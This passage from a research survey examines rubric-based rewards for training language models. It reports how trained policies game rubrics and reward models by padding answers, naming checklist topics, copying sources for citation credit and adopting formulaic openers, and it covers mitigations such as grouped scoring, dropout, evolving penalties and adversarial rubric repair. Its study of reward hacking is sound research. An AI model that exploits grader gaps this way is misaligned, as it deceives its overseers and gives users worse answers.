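| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Safety disclaimers improved most, probably because a policy can add the same sentence to almost any medical answer. The list-free judges did not rate the answers as safer as a result. This explanation fits the results for incorrect statements less well. Answers met those criteria slightly more often after training, but the list-free judges gave the answers lower marks for factual correctness. Either length partly affected the judges' marks, or the criteria missed many of the new errors.

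Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues recommend including negative criteria, which they call pitfalls, for frequent or high-risk errors. The RubricHub rubrics in this experiment had no criteria with negative weights, so their few items about what an answer should not contain appeared as requirements to meet.

The instructions for writing rubrics can also make the list favour content. *QUBRIC* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to compare a better answer with a worse one and summarise "the core contents that the ideal response should contain". If the worse answer has a flaw, the model must write a criterion that describes the correct behaviour. A wrong dose might become "states the correct dose", which an answer can satisfy while giving the wrong dose of another medicine.

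HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. On its prompts, the same trained policy met 49.3% of the presence-based criteria, up from 40.6%, while its rate on absence-based criteria barely changed, from 71.2% to 70.9%. List-free judges again rated the policy less correct, less concise and worse overall, but by smaller margins, with overall quality falling by only 0.24 points.

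Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller drop is consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, but that balance can't have affected the list-free judges' ratings, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges never saw them. The prompts are a more likely reason, since answers grew by a factor of only 1.7 on HealthBench, compared with 2.8. Properly testing whether balance reduces the drop would require training one policy on balanced rubrics and another on rubrics that mostly reward content.

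### Longer answers and more false claims

During training with the strong verifier, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of factual claims rose, as did the number of false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether these changes were associated with the presence-based criteria. They compared each prompt with itself across eight checkpoints because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the pattern in a comparison between different prompts.

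Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained somewhat more false claims (0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was unrelated to how many of these criteria they met (−0.01). This suggests that they contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. A patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more false claims. Meeting absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

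These correlations are weak evidence of a cause. Rubric scores and length both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing for a cause by changing the weights or adding negative criteria. They also ran each setting only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

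### What other experiments found

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fills some of these gaps by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, repeating the training three times from different random seeds, and using different judges. In medicine, the smaller model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's score on those criteria fell from 62.5 to 29.5. One trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

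Most of the decline came early. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, so a developer who checked only the finished model would find the problem late.

The researchers also trained policies for other subjects. In the table, appropriateness is a score out of 100 for whether answers address the main request first, suit the user, avoid repetition and unnecessary material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns give the share of blind comparisons, excluding ties, in which a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

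| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal therefore recurred in medicine but not in every field. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model for writing, but they disagreed almost completely about science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the trained model's science answers far more repetitive, yet still preferred them, apparently because they were more complete. GPT-5.6-luna put more weight on focus. Whether training made the science answers worse depends partly on how much a reader minds length, and a panel of models can't settle that.

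These results also complicate the explanation based on presence and absence. Appropriateness fell in science even though the science rubrics had criteria with negative weights. The medical, dialogue and writing rubrics had only positive weights, and appropriateness fell in two of those subjects and rose in the third. A positive weight isn't exactly the same as a presence-based criterion, but training with a rubric that has no penalties evidently doesn't always make answers worse.

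The study did test some causes directly. In the test with edited medical answers described earlier, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Optimising a policy against this reward would therefore favour adding names much more than keeping the advice.

Length alone did not explain the fall. Halving the maximum length of answers during training made them 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The prompts and rubrics were not enough to cause the fall either, because a model trained to imitate high-scoring answers from the same collection scored 66.3, well above the untrained model.

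The score rose to 34.2 when the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, for a direct answer that stayed in scope and suited the user. Since only the list changed, this is better evidence than a correlation that the list had left something out. But the change recovered less than a third of the loss, and the new criterion closely resembled what the physicians' criteria measure. The researchers mostly blame adding up separate criteria, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision.

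A quality can also decline when it is on the list. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubrics for general chat and sorted the criteria by subject. The total score kept rising while scores on the conciseness criteria steadily fell. Those criteria carried much less weight than the content criteria, so the model gained more by adding material than it lost by being wordy. A developer who adds "is concise" to a long list of required facts may get the same result.

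The trained chat model was still better than the original, even though training went on for too long. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to difficult chat prompts, its win rate rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8%, then averaged 67.4% over the last third of training. Xia and colleagues also found gains on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

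Answers can also get shorter. In the instruction-following run from *Autorubric*, the average answer shrank by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the number that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Experts had prepared the criteria, about seven per prompt, and the run lasted only 50 steps. A model gains less from adding facts when the rubric is a short list of the user's own requirements than when it lists 26 things to mention.

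There is little evidence from larger models. The runs on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tested only verifier error, and the list-free comparisons in Scoring Higher, Answering Worse stop at 8 billion. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters, and its average score rose by 5.2 points on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following. But they had already added the rubric against exploits, so their result doesn't show what a model of that size would do with an unrepaired list.

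## Can a fixed list be made safer without adding to it?

Huang and colleagues could write their rubric against exploits only because they had already seen them. A developer who does not know what a list lacks can still change how verdicts become a score, hide some criteria at random during training, or add a catch-all item that names no particular fault. Each of these has improved trained models in experiments, but only some lower the reward for an unlisted failure.

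### How easy items make up for a missed one

Most rubric rewards add up separate verdicts, so an answer that misses a critical item can make up the lost points with easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. Suppose a limewater rubric does cover the danger of a sealed flask, and it is used to score two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
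| Tells the reader to leave the flask vented | 5 | yes | no |
| Tells the reader to wear eye protection | 2 | yes | yes |
| Names calcium carbonate | 2 | no | yes |
| Gives the chemical equation | 2 | no | yes |
| Explains how to make limewater | 2 | no | yes |
| Score | | 7/13 = 0.54 | 8/13 = 0.62 |

Answer D wins even though it omits the one instruction that would stop the glass from bursting. Training makes this worse, because each criterion earns the same reward however hard it is to meet. A reminder about goggles fits almost any chemistry answer, but recognizing that the flask needs a vent requires understanding the experiment.

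One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the first two criteria form a safety group worth 7 points and the other three form a chemistry group worth 6, C beats D by 7/13 to 6/13.

Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving. If the criteria are independent, the return on meeting one of them more often is:

return = (group's share of the total weight) × (probability that the answer meets the rest of the group)

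Suppose the policy recommends eye protection in 90% of its answers and a vent in 10%. The return on recommending the vent rises from 5/13 (0.38) under the plain sum to 7/13 × 0.9 (0.48), while the return on recommending eye protection falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another. Adding one more two-point chemistry item that only D meets would put D ahead again, by 8/15 to 7/15. Grouping also has no effect on a fault that no criterion covers. If answer C told the reader to suck the limewater into a pipette by mouth, its score would stay the same under either method.

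### One score for the whole checklist

Another remedy is to show the judge the whole checklist and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with summing by training a 7-billion-parameter model under each method, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o and o3-mini each wrote a separate set of checklists. The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,000 HealthBench prompts and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

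| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating without a checklist | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| o3-mini checklists, verdicts summed | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| o3-mini checklists, one overall score | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o checklists, verdicts summed | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o checklists, one overall score | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The single score did better with both sets of checklists on both tests, although the GPQA results are noisy, with standard deviations of up to five points. Gunjal and colleagues think that a judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. They used simple weights of 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for a pitfall.

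These scores don't show whether the judge penalised anything that was not on the checklist. Its instructions were to rate overall quality "based on how well it satisfies the rubrics", which keeps the list central but does not forbid the judge from marking an answer down for something else. HealthBench uses different criteria from the training checklists, so part of the gain could come from unlisted qualities, though it could also come from meeting the listed ones more fully.

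### Which methods penalise an unlisted fault?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this more directly by training Qwen3-4B on the same medical criteria under several scoring methods, three times each. One method groups the criteria without changing their wording. In another, called ProRubric, a model rewrites each group as a paragraph ending in a failure clause, a condition that cancels the whole group's credit. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. An answer gets no credit for the group on emergencies if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

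The table gives each trained model's score on HealthBench and on the physicians' criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. The last two columns show how much each edit changed the reward in the test with edited answers, before any training. One edit adds a needless high-risk test, a fault that no criterion forbids. The other names a checklist topic without discussing it, as a rough control for the effect of extra text.

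| Scoring method | Physicians' criteria | HealthBench | Needless test added | Topic named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | | |
| Verdicts summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | −5.8 | −3.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | −4.5 | −1.7 |

The single overall score fell by 4.5 points when the needless test appeared, much more than the roughly one point that a paraphrase causes. Naming a topic lowered it by only 1.7 points, so extra text alone probably doesn't explain the drop. A judge that is given the list but isn't confined to it can therefore penalise at least some unlisted faults. Grouping the original criteria hardly affected the needless test, as expected, because that method uses only the listed items.

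ProRubric's scores changed the most, but it also deducted 3.8 points for naming a topic, so added text may account for more of the change. Its failure clauses also add to the list, since a model writes them for each question and they can name faults missing from the checklist. When the researchers removed most of these clauses, the score on the physicians' criteria fell only from 36.8 to 34.5, so the clauses explain a small part of the improvement.

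None of the methods penalized an answer much for leaving out its most important advice. Deleting that advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points under the sum, 0.8 with grouping, 1.2 with an overall score and 2.2 with ProRubric. In the grouped versions, many groups had probably failed already and so had no credit left to lose.

Training with grouping and overall scoring recovered about a third of what training on the sum had lost on the physicians' criteria, but every trained version still scored far below the untrained model. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with the untrained model's 3,000, because adding material to satisfy another group still raised the reward. GPT-5.6-luna, judging without a rubric, picked the untrained model over ProRubric in 80% of the medical comparisons that had a winner, and over the model trained on the sum in 94%.

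The all-or-nothing rule itself seems to matter little. Partial credit for each group gave 36.3 on the physicians' criteria, and putting everything in one group gave 36.9. But with one group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of rollouts received identical rewards and so gave the policy no learning signal. In all the better methods, no criterion earns points on its own.

There are two reasons not to favour ProRubric over the simpler methods in medicine. First, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the trained models, and when GPT-5.6-luna graded them instead, the criteria with unchanged wording did slightly better (22.4 against 20.3). Second, an overall score requires no rewriting and varied less between training runs. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points of appropriateness lost under the sum, while the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2. The researchers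 suggest that criteria requiring a real derivation, not just a mention, overload a judge that has to consider several at once.

With an overall score, the developer can no longer see which criterion an answer failed. Being able to see this was one of the main reasons for using a list.

### Removing criteria at random

A policy can exploit a weak judge more easily when the criteria stay the same at every training step. Once it finds a template that earns credit for being "well-organized", every later step reinforces that template. *Rubric Dropout* removes a new random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at every step. Within each step, all rollouts for a prompt get the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable. The name comes from dropout, which switches off random units in a neural network so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

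The researchers graded each policy every 20 steps with two judges, on prompts outside the training data. The proxy judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also the training judge. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger but cost 20 times as much, so they did not use it in training. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on difficult medical prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. The table gives average gold scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

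| Subject and model size | No dropout | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout also reduced verifier error. When half the criteria were removed for the largest science model, the share of criteria that the proxy credited but the gold judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%.

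Almost every figure in the table comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the medical run that used the 4-billion-parameter model and 50% dropout, the gold score averaged 23.1, compared with 26.2 in the original run, and was no better than without dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Dropout mostly slows the decline rather than preventing it. Without dropout, the largest science model reached a gold score of 67.5, ten points above the dropout runs' average late in training. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropout, but a developer would need the expensive judge or another independent signal to identify that moment.

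The results depend on what share of the criteria is removed and which ones are removed together. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria left the largest model slightly worse off than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little. Duplicates weaken the method, because if three criteria require the same thing and each has an even chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria as a block raised gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the largest of those gains is measured against the disappointing repeat run. Giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most lowered the medical gold score from 28.2 to 27.0.

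Hiding listed items cannot supply a missing one. Under the three-item limewater rubric from the first section, answer B beat answer A only by mentioning eye protection, and its advice to stopper the flask lost it no points. If a training step hides the eye protection item, the two answers tie, and B wins otherwise. No selection of items can put A ahead, because none of them covers stoppering the flask.

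The mathematics of the method leads to the same conclusion. If dropout removes each criterion with probability f, a rollout's average lead over its group is (1 − f) times its lead under the full list. GRPO then rescales the scores, which cancels this factor because it is the same for every rollout. Dropout also adds noise, especially where a lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. B's lead over A depends entirely on eye protection, so dropout would make the push towards B less regular but never reverse it.

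Dropout can still protect an unlisted quality indirectly. The test prompts had different criteria from the training rubrics, and the largest medical model met 44% of the test criteria for context awareness with 50% dropout, compared with 31% without it. The policy had probably moved less far towards fixed templates. That would slow the neglect of unlisted qualities, but it would not discourage dangerous advice that a policy already gives.

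### Catch-all items

A developer can also add an item broad enough to cover faults that nobody has thought of. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes adding a "universal requirement" to every checklist after early models wrote overviews instead of answers. It requires a response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to suit the context in tone. Its weight is 100, the maximum for an item. The paper's main experiments do not compare training with and without the requirement, so its contribution is unknown.

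*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did test a similar item, the added criterion for a direct, suitable answer. This criterion recovered part of the loss under the sum and also helped the other scoring methods. On the physicians' criteria, the score rose from 36.7 to 44.1 under overall scoring and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, so it was harder for a policy to ignore than a minor item on conciseness would probably be.

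With the catch-all in place and verdicts summed, adding a needless test, the unlisted fault, now lowered the reward by 4.6 points. But the judge applied the catch-all inconsistently, as its verdicts on the untrained model's answers show.

| Version of the answer | Judge marked the catch-all unmet |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Paraphrased | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation added | 80.5% |
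| Checklist terms added | 81.7% |

The judge reacted about as strongly to harmless extra terms as to bad advice, and deleting the key sentence made little more difference than paraphrasing did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the "unmet" verdicts and rated as unwarranted 52% of those on the original answers and 67% of those on answers that had only gained detail.

An item with so many false alarms can still help, because GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, and a false alarm on every rollout in a group cancels out. False alarms that fall mainly on long answers push the policy towards shorter ones, which was useful here because the medical answers were much too long. The same verdicts could do harm on a task where good answers have to be long.

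Broad items are also a poor substitute for specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed list of four items requiring every answer to be correct, complete, concise and useful. When the verdicts were summed, the list scored 24.7 on HealthBench, about the same as a rating without a checklist. In a separate experiment with overall scoring, the generic list scored 29.0, compared with 37.2 for checklists written for each prompt. Nearly any fault would violate one of the four items, but the items don't help a judge find it.

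Specific questions can expose faults that a judge misses when it rates an answer as a whole. In an example from the *Checklists* paper, a judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. With a checklist that included an item on accuracy, the same judge gave the translation 95 and the jumble 0. A broad checklist item can also let faults through, as may have happened with the items against incorrect statements in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

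However, writing specific items for every prompt takes expert time. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that in medicine, general rubrics are often poorly suited to errors that depend on context, while rubrics for individual prompts can capture subtle errors but are expensive and hard to reuse. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians selected, revised and extended machine-written rubrics for 7,034 examples. Training on these raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on difficult HealthBench prompts from 5.2% to 22.9%, but according to the paper, the approach is hard to extend to rare situations. An unlisted fault is also most likely to go unnoticed in those situations.

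### From one principle to 329 criteria

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested the broadest possible list, which has one item. In constitutional AI, a model guided by written principles gives the training feedback in place of people. The researchers replaced the usual long list of principles with a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models they trained this way became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in goals such as power, although the principle didn't mention any such goals.

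This is evidence that a general principle can cover failures without naming them. But Kundu and colleagues concluded that such a principle only partly removes the need for a list, because detailed principles still gave finer control over specific harms. The result also depended on scale, since they report it for their largest models.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) identifies a problem with relying on the principle alone. A model has to infer what "good for humanity" means from its training data, which may represent some perspectives better than others, and developers may not discover the resulting bias until after release. A judge with a vague criterion has the same problem. It can penalise the stoppered flask only if it recognises the danger, and it may also penalise an answer for an opinion or style that its training has biased it against. With a narrow list, a developer can at least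 read the criteria and notice that they omit glassware.

Anthropic's more recent constitution for Claude also addresses this trade-off. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes it, clear rules are predictable and easier to evaluate but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt to new situations. The paper argues that a constitution favouring judgement should in principle be more robust when circumstances change.

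*From Constitutions to Control* (2026), by contrast, turns that constitution into 329 separately scored criteria, grouped into eight families and 50 subsections. Some are specific, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback, while others are broad and concern how a response should balance competing considerations. Each criterion has its own weight, so a developer can make a model less harsh by changing a weight. But a failure that fits none of the specific criteria can lower the score only through a broad one, so the developer again relies on the judge to recognise it.

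## Can the list grow while the model trains?

A catch-all item works only if the judge recognises an unnamed fault every time it grades an answer. A developer can instead name a fault once, when it first appears, and add it to the list. Training produces new answers for the developer to read at every step, and the faults that the reward encourages become more common in them. Huang and colleagues developed their rubric against exploits by reading such answers. In newer methods, a language model reads the answers and writes new criteria while training continues.

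### Comparing new answers with old ones

Rezaei and colleagues developed one such method, OnlineRubrics. It starts from a human-written rubric for each prompt and extends it at every training step:

1. The current policy and a control policy each answer the prompt eight times. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, reads the answers in pairs, one from each policy. It looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights.
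3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the rollouts on the old and new criteria together, and the policy updates.

Rezaei and colleagues use pairs because they found that models identify new criteria more easily by comparing two answers than by reading one. Each important criterion the method adds also lowers the upper limit on the gradient error described earlier.

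The method expanded the 20-item rubric for the glyoxal question with a three-point item for staying in one language throughout. A chemist writing a rubric probably wouldn't think of that. However, the instructions to o3-mini mention language switching by name, so the researchers already knew about the problem.

The table compares ways of extending the human-written rubrics for everyday prompts. The universal requirement is the catch-all item from the *Checklists* paper. The next row uses criteria that o3-mini wrote from single answers. All figures are win rates in percent.

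| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With a universal requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

With the previous policy as the control, OnlineRubrics scored 8.6 points higher on AlpacaEval and 4.1 higher on Arena-Hard than fixed rubrics. Correcting for length removes most of the AlpacaEval gain, and the method then scores level with the universal requirement, a single sentence that never changes. On scientific prompts, the model trained with this version won 56.5% of its comparisons with the untrained model, slightly less than the model trained with criteria from single answers (57.1%). With the initial model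 as the control, the win rate rose to 61.0%.

The method has also done badly when another group used it. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran it on medical prompts in *EvoRubrics* and tested the resulting models on 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 12.6 before training, 15.8 after training with fixed rubrics, and 5.9 after training with OnlineRubrics. At 8 billion parameters, the two methods were about equal, with OnlineRubrics at 20.2 and fixed rubrics at 20.5. Each figure comes from one run, with only four rollouts per prompt, so the settings may not have suited the method.

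### Keeping the criteria that separate answers

A list that gains eight items at every step soon becomes too long to grade against. OnlineRubrics avoids this by starting a new set of additions each time a prompt comes up. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps some of its additions. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long report with citations.

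Before training, a language model searches for material on each question and uses what it finds to write criteria. These criteria stay on the list permanently. During training, the agent writes eight reports per question, and GPT-4.1 reads all eight along with the agent's search results and the current criteria. GPT-4.1 then proposes positive criteria, for strengths or facts missing from the list, and negative criteria, for faults.

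After the judge has scored the eight reports, the system drops any added criterion on which they all got the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps at most five per question. This rule favours criteria that divide the reports evenly. If each report either passes or fails, a fault in four of the eight gives a standard deviation of 0.50, and a fault in one gives 0.33. The system can therefore drop a criterion against a rare but dangerous fault and keep five about common stylistic differences.

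Shao and colleagues give copied text as an example of what a negative criterion can catch. The agent also earns reward for citations that support its claims, and it can make its citations look more precise by copying passages word for word from its sources. A criterion against copying removes that advantage. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the agent copied or how much such a criterion reduced copying.

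One small demonstration measured how a growing rubric affects irrelevant code in a model's answers. The model was trained on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (a technique in which a language model looks up documents before it answers). The initial rubric had one item, which required the survey to mention the first paper on the technique. Some of the model's answers contained Python code, including a program that supposedly created the survey. The initial rubric did not forbid this, but the growing list soon included a criterion against irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained such code as training went on. A single request is too little evidence to show how reliably the method finds such faults.

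In the full experiment, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to two points, and the gap widened over 2,500 steps. This is a modest part of the total gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the finished agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The model writing the criteria did not need to be stronger than the policy. When Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, was both writer and judge, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

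### Adding penalties to a reward model

A preference reward model has no list of failures, but a policy can still learn to exploit its habits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model and build a list of those exploits beside it. Their method, Dynalize, uses this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of active penalties that the answer triggers)

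They set λ to 0.5, so a reply that scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties gets 0.4 and ranks below a plainer reply that scores 0.9 and triggers none.

Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 rollouts from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups. It is also given their scores, whether each one beat its group's average, and the penalties already in force. It looks for flaws that the reward model wrongly rewards. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two groups, and each round adds at most one penalty. A second check rejects proposals that overlap with an existing penalty. This process runs in the background, so training does not have to wait. A smaller model checks every rollout against the active penalties, and a penalty lapses when no sampled rollout triggers it.

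Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and story writing. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The researchers tested the model's counselling on MindEval, where it talks to simulated patients and a judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6. A separate benchmark scored the stories out of 100.

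| | Best checkpoint | Average late in training | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. With Dynalize, the average MindEval score late in training was 0.45 points higher. Because GLM 5.2 had both written the penalties and judged the conversations, the researchers had two other models judge the same conversations. The gaps with those judges were 0.46 and 0.64 points. Stopping the run without penalties at its best checkpoint would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45 points, but a developer would have needed the benchmark to know when to stop.

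The clearest example of an exploit is opening replies with "Okay". Under the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began this way rose from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until step 47, when the list gained a penalty for conversational filler that included "Okay, so" among its examples. One such reply does no harm, but a counsellor who begins most replies this way sounds mechanical. The largest improvement on MindEval was in natural, unformulaic language, from 2.52 to 3.66.

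In story writing, the policy trained without penalties ended up using the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. It also became repetitive in its private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end, it named the online forum that the prompts came from in 59% of its reasoning traces, up from 1%.

### Retraining the reward model instead

Baldo and colleagues tested whether they could correct a reward model's faults directly instead of penalising their effects, using the faults that Dynalize had found in counselling. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies to the same prompts and added them to the roughly 30,000 examples the reward model was originally trained on. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and had scored in the top quarter, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty.

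The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set (78.6% against 78.5%). When the researchers trained a policy against it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

A Dynalize run with the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20. One clearly different penalty was for replies too short to show any warmth, such as "Night.", whereas many of the old penalties were for long-windedness. Another was for asking patients what they had noticed during an exercise they had not yet tried. But several old faults came back almost unchanged, including stacked questions, menus of possible answers, and restating the patient's words before asking a question. So retraining seems to have left some old habits in place and allowed new ones to develop.

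The test may also underestimate what retraining can do. Since the preferred replies already had high scores, the old reward model probably ranked many of the new pairs correctly, and training on such pairs changes it little. Pairs in which it had scored the faulty reply higher would have changed it more. Still, while any reward model stays fixed, the policy training against it can find its remaining errors, and the next correction can begin only after that happens.

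### Repairing the list before training

Trying to cheat the rubric before a policy does can reveal some gaps earlier. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, in which an attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the defective answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

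In one of their examples, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. An attacker could similarly write the stoppered-flask answer before any policy produced it, provided the attacker thought of the danger and the quality judge detected it.

Yang and colleagues tested how often a rubric scored the better of two answers higher. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt did so 70.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote compliant answers with no deliberate defect. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement there came from better wording rather than a longer list.

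In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria among the best answers. They argue that training goes wrong mainly because rewards fail to separate excellent answers from great ones. An untrained policy rarely writes such answers, so they take examples from stronger models or from rewrites and derive criteria from the differences between them. This can reveal faults that a comparison with poor answers would miss.

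In tests by Yang and colleagues, this method's rubrics were right 74.0% of the time. Both methods also helped in training. A 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on rubrics written directly from the prompts, 31.9% with *Chasing the Tail*, and 33.6% with RubricArmor. Neither method can react to a habit that appears only during training, such as opening most replies with "Okay", unless its models happened to include that habit in the rubrics beforehand.

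### Training the criterion writer

In all these methods, an ordinary language model follows instructions to write the criteria. Two other projects train that model alongside the policy, so that it learns which criteria are useful.

Ding and colleagues use one base model with two small sets of additional weights, one for answering prompts and one for writing rubrics. The rubric writer earns reward for separating the policy's answers, covering different subjects, resembling a prepared rubric, and helping the policy revise its answers. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 20.8 on the difficult HealthBench conversations, five points more than with fixed rubrics.

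Without the prepared rubrics, the model still scored 18.9 on HealthBench, but on another medical benchmark it fell to 11.3, below the untrained model's 15.1. Ding and colleagues warn that a writer and a policy built from the same model may amplify each other's biases. Rewarding the writer for resembling an existing rubric is a safeguard, but it also discourages the writer from adding criteria that the rubric lacks, which makes unlisted faults harder to discover.

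*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains why the writer needs some such anchor. DynamicRubric writes new criteria for each set of answers and rewards the writer for criteria that split the set. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward for that criterion is:

v × (1 − v)

The reward is highest when half the answers pass. It stays the same if every verdict is reversed, so "mentions eye protection" and "does not mention eye protection" earn the same amount. A trivial criterion, such as whether an answer begins with a vowel, could earn the maximum. The method therefore adds a second reward for criteria that correctly rank a separate group of answers whose right order is already known.

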